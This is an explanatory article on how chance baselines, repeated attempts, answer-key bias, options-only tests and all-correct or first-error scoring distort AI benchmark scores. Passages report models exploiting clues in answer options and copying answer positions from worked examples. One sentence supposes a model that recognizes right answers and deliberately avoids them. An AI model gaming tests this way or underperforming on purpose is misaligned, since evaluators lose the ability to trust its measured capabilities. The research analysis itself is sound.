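A guesser misses a four-option question m times in a row with probability 0.75^m, so its expected coverage, the share of questions it gets right at least once, is 1 − 0.75^m. This is 44% with two attempts, 76% with five and 94% with ten. The best of ten guessers on a 100-question test has an expected score of only 31.8%, because one guesser is chosen for the whole test, whereas repeated sampling picks the best attempt at each question. A guesser who never repeats an answer to the same question reaches 100% coverage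 in four attempts.

Researchers usually estimate coverage from a larger pool of attempts. If c of s attempts at a problem are right, the estimated chance that a random selection of m contains at least one right answer is

1 − C(s − c, m)/C(s, m).

With two right answers in eight attempts, the estimate for m = 4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Few researchers would report coverage on four-option questions, but tests without listed options can have a similar problem. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) examined a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved all of them when given 8,192 attempts per problem. Someone picking at random from those 30 values would have a 95% chance of solving any given problem within 89 attempts.

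Repeated attempts can also turn low average accuracy into high coverage. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a very small model, Pythia-160M, solved 0.27% of competition problems from the MATH dataset in one attempt and 57% in 10,000 attempts. A fixed-accuracy responder with a 0.27% chance on every attempt would have solved practically all of them. The model's chances must therefore have varied widely between problems and been close to zero on many.

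### A baseline that lists common answers

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the gain from repeated sampling a guesser could match without reading the problem. They suspected that coverage rises partly because a few answers, such as small whole numbers, are right for many problems. Their baseline ranks the answers in a benchmark's training set by frequency and gives the same list for every test problem. Its coverage after m attempts is the share of test problems whose answer is among the first m on the list.

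On mathematical and factual questions, this baseline beat repeated sampling for some models. For others, repeated sampling did about as well as a mixed strategy that took ten answers from the model and the rest from the list, so most of the model's attempts after the tenth added little beyond what guesses from the list would have.

The list never repeats an answer, while models often do. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) found that 256 answers to a problem typically included only about thirteen distinct ones. Over many attempts, a model can therefore do worse than the list even if its first few answers are much better.

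The objection is weaker for problems with long answers. A guesser has almost no chance of writing a working program, and in *Large Language Monkeys* the Pythia models solved none of the problems in CodeContests, a programming benchmark, in 10,000 attempts each. Programs also come with tests that can pick out a working one automatically, and coverage is then a useful measure because one working program is enough.

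Without such a check, a right answer among the attempts may be of little use. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) had Google's Gemini Flash propose several answers about a person's opinion. The right one was among them 73.2% of the time, but the model chose it in only 34.8% of those cases. A random choice among four different answers, one of them correct, would be right 25% of the time. The model's overall accuracy was therefore about 25% (0.732 × 0.348).

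Plain pass@k was still in use in 2026. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports it for up to 256 attempts, and *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses it with up to eight attempts to measure whether training has expanded a model's reasoning capability. Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if at least a set share of attempts is right. They compare a model that is right half the time on every problem with one that is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. With ten attempts, pass@k is 99.9% for the first model and 50% for the second. If at least 80% of attempts must be right, the first model's score approaches zero as the number of attempts grows, while the second's stays at 50%.

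This works only if the required share of correct attempts is above chance. Dragoi and colleagues report results at thresholds of 20% and 80%. Over many attempts at a four-option question, a guesser is right about 25% of the time, so it would pass the 20% threshold on every question and the 80% threshold on none.

The strictest rule requires every attempt to be right, which puts a guesser's expected score far below the ordinary chance score. On a five-option question, a guesser with ten attempts has an 89% chance of being right at least once. The chance of being right all ten times is about one in ten million (*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, 2025).

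## Models that beat chance without seeing the question

A model with no relevant knowledge can beat the chance score of 1/k if one letter is right more often than the others, or if the options contain clues. 1/k is then too low a baseline, and a score above it may not reflect the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Uneven answer keys

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) report in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* that the right answer in MMLU is A 23.1% of the time, B 24.5%, C 25.4% and D 27.0%, averaged over the test's 57 subjects. A program that always answers D would therefore average 27.0%. MMLU has 15,908 questions, and a uniform guesser would almost never score that far above 25% on so many, so the program would pass a statistical test against chance without reading the questions. The share of D has a standard deviation of 7.8 points across subjects, so always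 answering D would score about 35% in a subject one standard deviation above the average.

When some letters are the correct answer more often than others, researchers can use the share of the most common correct letter as the baseline. They can also shuffle the options so that each letter is correct equally often.

Some models favour one letter. GPT-2, a 2019 model, answered A almost every time in Moore and colleagues' tests and scored 23.1% on MMLU, exactly the share of questions whose correct answer is A. They made four versions of MMLU to expose such habits, each with one letter that is never right. Uniform guessing would still score 25% on average on each version. GPT-2 scored 0.7% on the version where A is never right and between 32% and 34% on the others. Mistral 7B fell from 39.3% on the ordinary test to 27.3% when A was never right, while LLaMA 3 lost only 1.4 points. Moore and colleagues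 propose reporting a model's lowest score on the four versions. They tested only small models, so they could not tell whether larger ones have the same habit.

### Clues in the options

Shuffling the options doesn't remove clues in their wording. For example, test writers may add qualifications to make the right answer strictly true, which makes it longer than the others. If the longest option is right on 40% of the questions, someone who always picks it scores 40%. A test-taker can also eliminate options that are false regardless of the question.

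A question-free baseline measures how much such clues help a model. Researchers hide the question and ask the model to choose from the options alone. If the question is about a picture or recording, they can instead hide the picture or recording and keep the question.

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran 17 open models on six benchmarks with the questions removed. Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% on MMLU. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, compared with 89.2% when given the full item. Scores were close to chance in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are often all numbers or just "true" and "false".

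Cao and colleagues attribute most of this to contamination, meaning that the models had seen the test questions during training. Shuffling the options barely changed the scores. But when they replaced the wrong options with ones from other questions in the same subject, Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU without the questions fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They infer that models had memorized particular sets of options. They also trained LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU questions from 15 subjects. Its options-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% in those subjects, and from 27.7% to 36.5% in 15 others.

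This shows that memorization can produce high scores without the question, but not that Qwen's scores came from it. Replacing the wrong options also removes hints about the question, so a model that had never seen the test would probably score lower too.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then read 180 samples of the reasoning that three models wrote before answering ARC items. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose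 the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

A model that can reconstruct a science question from its options and then answer it must know some science. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that a high options-only score doesn't by itself prove that the test or the model is flawed. Their evidence depends on whether the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The reasoning passed three standard checks, but the researchers still treat it as soft evidence.

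### Copying the pattern of earlier examples

The worked examples in a prompt can also reveal the answer. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) isolates this effect with a test called NonsenseQA. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of five to twenty random words, with four options that are also random words. The correct option is chosen at random, so nothing in a question or its options can help a model find it.

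They gave 13 open models five worked examples before each question. In each run, the right answer was in the same position in all the examples and all the test questions, so a model could score 100% by copying the position. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4% and Nemotron-Cascade-8B 95.2%. GPT-OSS openly referred to the examples' answers in its reasoning. Ministral-3-8B had the lowest average, at 40.3%. When the right answers were in random positions, all the models scored about 25%, according to the paper's text. (One of its tables lists 34% to 99% for this condition. No strategy could reach 99% on a random key, so that column probably comes from one of the fixed-position runs.)

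Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked models for the full text of the answer, which a second program matched to the closest option. Average scores fell to between 27% and 54%, so the new format weakened the effect without removing it. The format may also cause models to miss questions they would otherwise get right. On GPQA, with the options in their original order, GPT-OSS scored 46.7% with letters and 36.4% with dashes.

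The 95% figure shows that models can pick up a pattern from five examples. It doesn't show how many points they gain this way on ordinary benchmarks, because few real tests put every right answer in the same place.

### Seeing the options before or after reasoning

Options can also help a model that does see the question. Someone solving an equation can try each option instead of working out the answer, or notice that a result matches none of them and start again. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this effect with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. In one condition, a model saw the question and the options together and then reasoned. In another, it answered in its own words without seeing any options. In a third, it reasoned before seeing the options, then had to pick one immediately.

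A score with options should be higher than a free-text score even if the options contain no clues, because the model can guess. Raman and colleagues allow for this by defining exploitation as

A − [F + (1 − F)/k],

where A is accuracy with options and F is accuracy without them. The part in square brackets is the "know or guess" score of a test-taker who knows a share F of the answers. A model that gets 60% in free text and 78% with four options is eight points above the expected 70%.

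Large models that could see the options while reasoning tended to score well above this expectation. The gap was widest for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. When models saw the options only after reasoning, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-text performance.

Reasoning models complicate the third condition because most of them cannot answer without reasoning again once the options appear. The researchers could test the Qwen3 models properly because their reasoning can be switched off. These models, and the three largest models without built-in reasoning, scored higher when they saw the options first, even when the comparison counted a question as solved if either the free-text answer or the later choice was right.

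Part of the gap arises simply because a model may calculate a slightly wrong number and then choose the nearest option, which happens to be right. Across the models examined for this, it explained between 18% and 86% of the cases in which a model was wrong without the options but right with them. Strict marking of free-text answers could also widen the gap, because a program compared each answer with the official one and marked it wrong if it had extra decimal places that were incorrect.

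### Answering questions about unseen videos

Tests of video understanding offer a cleaner comparison, because a question about what happens in a video should be hard to answer without watching it. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions and options from six benchmarks, with and without the video. They also wrote a simple rule that picks an answer from the text of the question and options without a model.

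| Benchmark | Chance | Simple rule | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% |

The model kept about half of its accuracy without the video. Much of that is guessing, and the share falls to 29% after adjusting the scores for chance. The choice of baseline still matters on EgoSchema, where the model's score with the video is 76% of the way from chance to a perfect score, but only 63% of the way from the no-video score to a perfect score.

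General knowledge could explain these results, since some actions are more likely than others. Memorized test questions could also explain them, and Piercy and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate the two. A preference for certain letters doesn't explain the results, because shuffling the options changed scores by at most 1.3 points, and accuracy fell to roughly chance when the researchers hid the question and options but left the video.

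They also tested three agents, systems that search a long video in several steps. They scored each agent with the options shown from the start and with them shown only after the search. The two scores differed by at most 3.4 points in all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark. The options therefore helped mainly when the agent chose its answer, and did little to guide the search. Delaying the options doesn't remove their clues, because the agent can still use them in its final choice.

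### More options and "none of the above"

The simplest way to make blind guessing less likely to succeed is to add wrong options. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, compared with MMLU's four. But extra options also give a model more material to reason from, and Raman and colleagues found that harder sets of options did not reliably reduce exploitation of the options, and increased it for some models.

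Lee and Son (2026) went much further in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. They asked models to find the one misspelled sentence in a list of Korean sentences. They used 30 misspelled sentences and tested each one 1,000 times at every list length, with new correct sentences and a new order each time. The table shows accuracy with the harder of two pools of correct sentences. The last column is a rough prediction, explained below.

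| Model | 4 options | 100 options | Predicted for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 85.7% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 41% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 8% |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 0.1% |

The long lists separated models that looked similar on short ones. HyperCLOVA X did better than A.X 4.0 with four options and far worse with a hundred. About 63% of its answers on the long lists were among the first ten sentences, although the misspelled sentence was there only about 10% of the time. Lee and Son added irrelevant text to shorter lists to test whether prompt length was responsible, and concluded that it was a secondary factor for most models.

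They interpret the falls as evidence that four-option scores overstate competence. However, accuracy should fall even if a model's skill stays the same, because each extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake. The model has to distinguish the misspelled sentence from three others when there are four options and from 99 when there are a hundred, which is 33 times as many comparisons. If these comparisons were independent, a four-option accuracy of p would become p^33, which gives the predictions in the table. Every model did better than that, probably because some misspellings were easy to spot whatever the other sentences were, and others were hard. The falls alone therefore don't show that the four-option scores were inflated. The experiment covers only one task, and it relied on three automatic spell-checkers to determine which sentences were correct.

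Another remedy is to add a "none of the above" option, which is meant to stop models from answering by elimination. If the right answer is missing from the other options, a model that picks the least implausible of them will be wrong. Raman and colleagues added this option to every question and made it correct in 1/k of them, so that always choosing it would score no better than chance. They worded it "No other option is correct" because they shuffled the options.

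Most reasoning models, though not the Phi-4 models, scored 10 to 20 points lower when they first reasoned without options and then saw a set that included "no other option is correct". The change also narrowed the gap between reasoning models and others. When that option was the right answer, DeepSeek-R1 70B chose it 58% of the time and picked a wrong option the other 42%. The option was correct 85% of the times the model chose it, so the model did not choose it indiscriminately. But a lower score doesn't always mean that a model had relied on elimination. Some questions have a best answer among those listed but no single correct one, which makes "no other option is correct" open to dispute.

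### Filtering questions or removing the options

Test designers can also delete the questions that a model answers correctly from the options alone. Cao and colleagues did this and found that scores on the remaining questions were significantly lower. Part of that drop is expected even if models don't exploit cues in the options, because the deleted questions are probably easier than average.

Filtering also discards good questions by luck. Suppose 200 of 1,000 four-option questions contain clues that always lead a model to the right answer, and the model guesses on the other 800. It guesses about 200 of those correctly, so a filter that deletes every question the model gets right removes about 400, half of them sound. The model scores zero on the remaining 600, rather than the 25% expected from guessing, because the filter kept only the questions it got wrong. If the designers instead run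 the model three times, shuffling the options each time, and delete only the questions it always gets right, they lose about 12 sound questions to luck instead of 200. A filter based on one model may still miss clues that another model can use.

Some questions that models can answer from the options alone can be repaired by replacing an option. Balepur and colleagues describe one that asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right answer without seeing the question, by picking the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. They present this as an illustration and did not test such repairs on a whole benchmark.

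Removing the options gets rid of their clues, but many questions don't work without them. Raman and colleagues dropped questions that referred to the options, such as those asking "which of the following", and those that were incomplete sentences. This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, and not all of those had answers that a program could mark. Free-text answers can also give a more accurate picture of a model's mistakes. The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made.

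Strict marking can lower a score more than removing the options does. In Piercy and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% on EgoSchema with the options. When it answered in its own words, one AI judge accepted 22.6% of the answers and another accepted 30.2%. When a third program matched the answers to the closest option, 73.9% were right. Most of the drop under the judges therefore came from how strictly they marked, and their figures alone would overstate how much the model depended on the options.

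### Scores at and below chance

A model can score near 25% on a four-option test for reasons other than ignorance. GPT-2 scored 23.1% on MMLU by answering A, so its score is little evidence of what it knew. A formatting failure can also lower a capable model's score to chance or below. In Piercy and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 17.3% on QBench-Video without the video, far below the chance score of 37.3%. The official marking program had rejected 562 of its 868 answers because the letter was in brackets. A more lenient program scored the same answers at 50.8%. Counting invalid answers and how often the model chooses each letter would reveal either problem.

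If the answers are valid and the score is still reliably below chance, something is steering the model away from the right option. On 200 four-option questions, only about one guesser in 40 scores below 19%, so a score of 5% is very unlikely to be bad luck. The cause may be a fixed letter preference combined with an uneven answer key, wrong options that match a common misconception, or a model that recognizes the right answers and avoids them. Whatever the cause, the responses can help identify the right answers. If a model scores 5%, someone who rules out its choice and picks at random among the other three options will be right 0.95/3, or 32%, of the time. With only two options, reversing every answer would turn 5% into 95%.

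Developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model aim for chance-level accuracy rather than zero, because a model that scored close to zero would still have to be telling right answers from wrong ones. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of more than 3,000 four-option questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers use it to test "unlearning", further training meant to make a model lose this knowledge while keeping the rest. With four options per question, the target is 25%.

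Even so, 25% is an imperfect target. If the options contain clues, a model with no hazardous knowledge could score above it. Unlearning that only trained the model to answer C every time could also produce a score of 25%, if the correct answers are spread evenly across the four options. A chance score on WMDP does not prove that the knowledge is gone, since researchers have recovered some of it from models that appeared to have lost it.

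## Tests that require the same question to be answered correctly every time

Some benchmarks ask each question more than once and give credit only if every answer is right, a rule called all-correct scoring. This makes a lucky guess, or a habit of choosing A, less likely to earn credit. The repeats may be identical, or they may reorder the options or change the wording. A responder that guesses afresh each time on a question with k options gets all n answers right with probability (1/k)^n, which researchers usually state as the floor. This floor can be far too low, because a model that doesn't know an answer often makes the same guess every time.

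### Rotating the options

In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) introduce PoVisLE, a test of Polish language and culture in which each question is about an image. They mark its multiple-choice questions by circular evaluation. A question with three options appears in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and a model gets the point only if it picks the right option in all three. A model that always chooses the first option gets no points, because the right option comes first in only one of the three orders.

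Kołos and colleagues give the chance-level floor for a question with k options as (1/k)^k, which is 25% with two options, 3.7% with three and 0.39% with four. PoVisLE's questions have two to eight options, and the floor for its multiple-choice test questions averages 0.38%.

A guesser could instead settle on one option by its content and choose it wherever it appears. Its k answers are then all right or all wrong, so it expects to score 1/k, or 25% with four options. No one can do better without some knowledge or clue, because an all-correct score can't exceed the score on a single order. PoVisLE's multiple-choice questions have 4.29 options on average, so this guesser would score about 23%. (The paper does not give these figures, which follow from the scoring rule.)

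The researchers also tested six leading models without the images, and the results suggest that sticking to a guess is common. Multiple-choice scores ranged from 4.35% to 29.08%, all far above the stated floor. GPT-5.4 scored 23.95%, almost exactly what the consistent guesser would get. On yes/no questions, which appear only once each in PoVisLE, the six models scored between 48% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's 23.95% is therefore weak evidence that it could answer without the image, although some knowledge combined with some inconsistency could produce the same score.

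The choice of floor matters less for strong results. With the images, GPT-5.4 scored 62.52% on the multiple-choice questions, far above either floor. But this score isn't comparable with 62.52% on an ordinary test. If GPT-5.4 failed most of the other questions in only one order, its average accuracy in a single order could have been as high as 91%.

Like shuffling, rotating the options doesn't remove the clues in them. When the researchers removed the question and kept the image and options, the six models still scored between 39.5% and 56% on the multiple-choice questions.

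### Splitting a question into yes/no queries

In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025) adapted 20 visual tests from a 1976 battery written for people. They turned 808 questions into 3,046 queries, which cut the average chance score from 22.47% to 2.89%.

| Change | Subtests | Stated chance score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask yes or no about each of five options | 7 | 3.13% |
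| Mark five or eight related judgements as a group | 3 | 0.23% to 3.13% |
| Ask if A matches B, if A differs from B, and both again with A and B swapped | 3 | 6.25% |
| Ask for the same route in both directions | 1 | 1.00% |
| Add two yes/no queries to a question about matching edges | 1 | 3.65% |
| No change, as guessing rarely worked | 5 | 0% to 4.76% |

The 3.13% in the first row is 0.5^5, the chance that five coin-flip guesses are all right. But if exactly one of five options is right, a guesser should say yes less often than half the time. Saying yes one time in five gives a success rate of 0.2 × 0.8^4, or 8.2%. A guesser who picks one option, says yes to it and no to the rest succeeds 20% of the time, as on the original question. Exactly one option is right in six of the seven subtests. In the other, a puzzle about fitting shapes together, several options can be right.

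Similarly, someone who guesses once whether A matches B and answers all four queries accordingly scores 50% instead of 6.25%. Over the whole battery, a guesser who kept to one answer per question would average about 15%. These figures also follow from the rules and do not appear in the paper.

In one of the matching tests, the task is to decide whether two drawings could show the same cube. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, got all four queries right on 24 of the 42 pairs, or 57.1%. That is nine times the stated floor, but less than one standard error above the 50% expected from a consistent guesser. University students scored 98.3% on a sample of the same test.

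GPT-5.5 was also consistent, giving the same label to a statement and its negation only 4.76% of the time, whereas random guessing would do so half the time. If its four answers had been independent, an all-correct score of 57.1% would have required 87% accuracy per query, and about 23% of the linked pairs would have contradicted each other. Huang and colleagues cite the low contradiction rates of the best models as evidence that their gains were not lucky guesses, but a model that guessed once and kept its other answers consistent with that guess would never contradict itself either.

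The design catches models that always give the same label. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so throughout the three matching tests and scored zero on each. If each query had counted separately, it would have scored 50%.

All-correct scoring may also explain why most models scored between 30% and 60% on a simple test of identical pictures, when the researchers expected scores near either 100% or chance. Five independent answers, each with 79% to 90% accuracy, would give an all-correct score in that range.

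### Ten tries and the minimum success guessing rate

Two studies from IBM Research Brazil used ten tries to examine how accurate a model must be to answer consistently. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with an "oracle" that has the same chance of being right on every try. It defines the minimum success guessing rate for j right answers in M tries as the lowest rate at which the oracle would "always" get at least j right. The table lists this rate for ten tries, as given in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, next to the chance that a guesser or a responder with 90% accuracy reaches each total.

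| Right answers needed | Guesser, five options | Responder with 90% accuracy | Minimum success guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | over 99.9% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 62.4% | over 99.9% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 32.2% | over 99.9% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 12.1% | over 99.9% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 3.3% | over 99.9% | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 99.8% | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.09% | 98.7% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.008% | 93.0% | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 73.6% | 0.99 |
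| 10 | 0.00001% | 34.9% | 0.9999 |

"Always" can't be literal, since an oracle with any rate below 1 will sometimes fail. Neither paper gives the probability that "always" stands for, but the rates in the table give success between 99.6% and 99.97% of the time.

A model with 99% accuracy gets ten out of ten about 90% of the time (0.99^10), and one with 90% accuracy does so about a third of the time. *Improving Score Reliability* is therefore wrong to conclude that a model can only get ten out of ten if its success rate is above 0.9999. A rate that high makes a perfect result almost certain, but lower rates can also produce one. By the usual 95% standard, ten right answers in a row only rule out an accuracy below 74%. They are still strong evidence that the model isn't guessing anew each time, since such guessing would produce them about once in ten million tries.

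Pinhanez and colleagues considered 0.9999 excessive. They instead called a model "sure" of an answer if it chose the same option at least nine times out of ten, even if that option was wrong. They treated this as equivalent to an oracle with a rate of 0.99. The table shows that a responder with 90% accuracy would also pass this test on 74% of questions.

In their results on MedQA, a set of five-option medical questions, a small IBM model called Granite 3.1 2B Instruct had an average accuracy of 29.6%. It was right at least nine times out of ten on 22% of the questions. Someone who made a new random guess each time would do that on about four questions in a million, while someone who kept repeating their first guess would do so on 20%. On another 53% of the questions, Granite chose the same wrong option at least nine times out of ten.

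These figures are for a low "temperature". Raising this setting makes a model's choice of words more random, so its answers vary more. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, Llama 3 8B was sure of 53% of its answers at a temperature of 0.3 but only 11% at 1.0. Its average accuracy fell much less, from 59% to 43%. An all-correct score over identical repeats therefore depends partly on the temperature the tester chooses.

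### Repeating a question or changing its options

Altering the options is a harder test than repeating the question word for word. *Improving Score Reliability* used 26 versions of each MedQA question. Some shuffled the options, some replaced a wrong option with "none of the above", and others paired the right option with a single wrong one. Both IBM studies tested MedLlama3, a small medical model, so their results can be roughly compared. When questions were repeated unchanged at low temperature, MedLlama3 was right at least nine times out of ten on 71% of them. When the options were altered, it was right on at least 90% of the versions for only 34% of the questions, and on all 26 for 18%.

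GPT-4o was much more consistent. It got 85% of the original questions right, and 73% of questions right in all 26 versions. Its average accuracy over the versions was 90%, higher than on the originals because many versions had only two or three options. If its answers to the different versions had been independent, with 90% accuracy on each, it would have got about 6% of questions right in all 26 (0.9^26).

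The study combines the two scores by multiplying ordinary accuracy by 1 minus the gap between ordinary and all-correct accuracy. For MedLlama3, this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. The combined score penalizes inconsistency but not guessing. On five-option questions, a guesser who chose the same content every time would have no gap and score 0.20, while one who guessed again each time would score about 0.16.

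### Why all-correct scores usually beat p^n

When models answer the same question several times, p^n usually underestimates the all-correct score because some tasks are harder than others, which is also why it can underestimate success on a chain. If the tries at each question are independent, differences in difficulty can only raise the all-correct score above p^n.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well AI agents interpret satellite images of changing land, shows the size of the effect in recent models. Each model answered 226 questions three times. The table compares the share of questions each model answered correctly all three times with p^3, where p is the model's average accuracy over the three passes. All percentages are calculated from the published counts.

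| Model | Average accuracy | Predicted by p^3 | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 70.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 53.1% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 52.8% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 52.5% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 23.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 6.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31.1% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

Every model did much better than p^3 predicts. The table also shows that average accuracy isn't enough to predict consistency. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Flash were almost equally accurate, but their all-correct scores ranged from 68% to 77%. Qwen 3.7 Flash was nine points less accurate than GPT-6 Luna but had a slightly higher all-correct score, because it more often repeated its mistakes on the same questions.

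The size of the drop also depended on the type of task. For the six leading models, requiring three right answers lowered the score by 6.8 points on mapping questions but by only 2.4 points on questions they could answer by calculating from recorded data.

Repeated runs can also distinguish models that score similarly on a single run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three of its runs, although the confidence intervals for the two models' first-run scores overlapped.

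Accuracy on whole groups also exceeds p^n when the judgements in a group differ but draw on the same skill. In Huang and colleagues' card-rotation test, GPT-5.5 was right on 88.12% of single judgements. If its errors were independent, it would be expected to get 36.4% of the groups of eight entirely right. It got 50%, but with only 20 groups this difference could be luck. On a figure-classification test with 28 groups, it got 39% entirely right compared with an expected 21%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

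### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) is a recent test of this kind. It covers tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on its 544 questions, which form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader.

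Kelly and colleagues call the stricter measure "family pass^4". Here pass^4, unlike pass@4, requires all four tries at a question to be right, so passing a family's four questions takes 16 right answers. The scores support this reading. If a family needed only one right answer per question, a model that was wrong 4% of the time would fail at most 16% of families and score at least 84%, or 82% if its accuracy was 95.5% rounded up. One of the top five scored 80.5%, so the measure must involve more than four answers.

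With 16 independent answers, p^n predicts a score of 52% for a model with 96% accuracy and 72% for one with 98%. All five models did better because their errors were concentrated in a few families. A model with 97% accuracy and the average family score of 85.8% would get about 65 of its 2,176 answers wrong, and these errors would fall in about 19 families, or three to four per family. If the errors were independent, they would affect more than 50 families.

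Much of this concentration may come from visual perception tasks, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. But all five leading models scored 100% on the family version of pass@4, meaning that each answered correctly at least once in every family, so the errors were not simply due to tasks that the models could never do.

Weaker models had a much wider gap between the share of questions they answered correctly at least once in four tries and the share they answered correctly all four times. The gap ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 points for the least consistent.

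The researchers chose questions that models had already got wrong, so these scores don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in everyday use. They tried each original question four times on five models available in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one model made a mistake. They also required that a failure would seem absurd for a leading model. A random sample of simple questions would probably produce higher scores and a smaller gap between the scores for one try and for many.

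## Two benchmarks that stop counting at the first mistake

All-correct scoring gives three right answers out of four the same score as none. First-error scoring is less severe. It gives credit for each right answer before the first mistake, so the order of the questions matters. If each of four questions is worth a quarter of the credit, someone who gets only the first wrong scores 0, while someone who gets only the last wrong scores 75%. Two benchmarks from 2026 use first-error scoring, one for long audio recordings and one for videos. Models score much lower under it than their accuracy on single questions would suggest, and a good part of the gap comes from how the score is calculated.

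### Three linked questions about a recording

In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 360 recordings lasting from ten minutes to 2.7 hours. Each recording has three ordinary four-option questions and a separate chain of three four-option questions, which makes 1,080 questions of each type.

To make a chain, the researchers first alter the recording at one to three places by adding a sound, silencing or muffling a passage, or changing its volume or speed. Suppose they add a dog's bark at two points in an interview. The first question asks how many barks there are and when a particular one occurs. The next asks what the speakers are discussing at that moment, and the last asks how that topic relates to another part of the interview. Several wrong options describe what happens at the other altered places, so someone who picks the wrong bark will find later options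 that fit the mistake.

Each right answer before the first mistake earns a third of the credit. A guesser gets the first question right with probability 1/4, the first two with probability 1/16 and all three with probability 1/64, so the expected score is

(1/3) × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64) = 7/64, or 10.9%.

Three quarters of a guesser's chains score zero, and one in 64 scores full marks. The score on a single chain has a standard deviation of 21.3 points, so the standard error of the mean score over 360 chains is 21.3/√360, or about 1.1 points. About 95% of guessers therefore score between 8.7% and 13.1%.

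### How much of the drop comes from the rule

Without any audio, GPT-5.4 scored 40.9% on the ordinary questions and 10.4% on the chains. First-error scoring explains only part of this drop, because the two sets contain different questions and those in the chains are harder to guess. If GPT-5.4 had answered each chain question with 40.9% accuracy, its chain score would have been about 21.5%. When each chain question was marked separately, GPT-5.4 got between 22% and 34% right, depending on the question's place in the chain. A responder with 24% accuracy on every question would score 10.4% on the chains.

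The 40.9% is surprising because the researchers had discarded ordinary questions that a language model answered correctly without the audio in at least two of three tries. GPT-5.4 evidently used clues that this filter missed.

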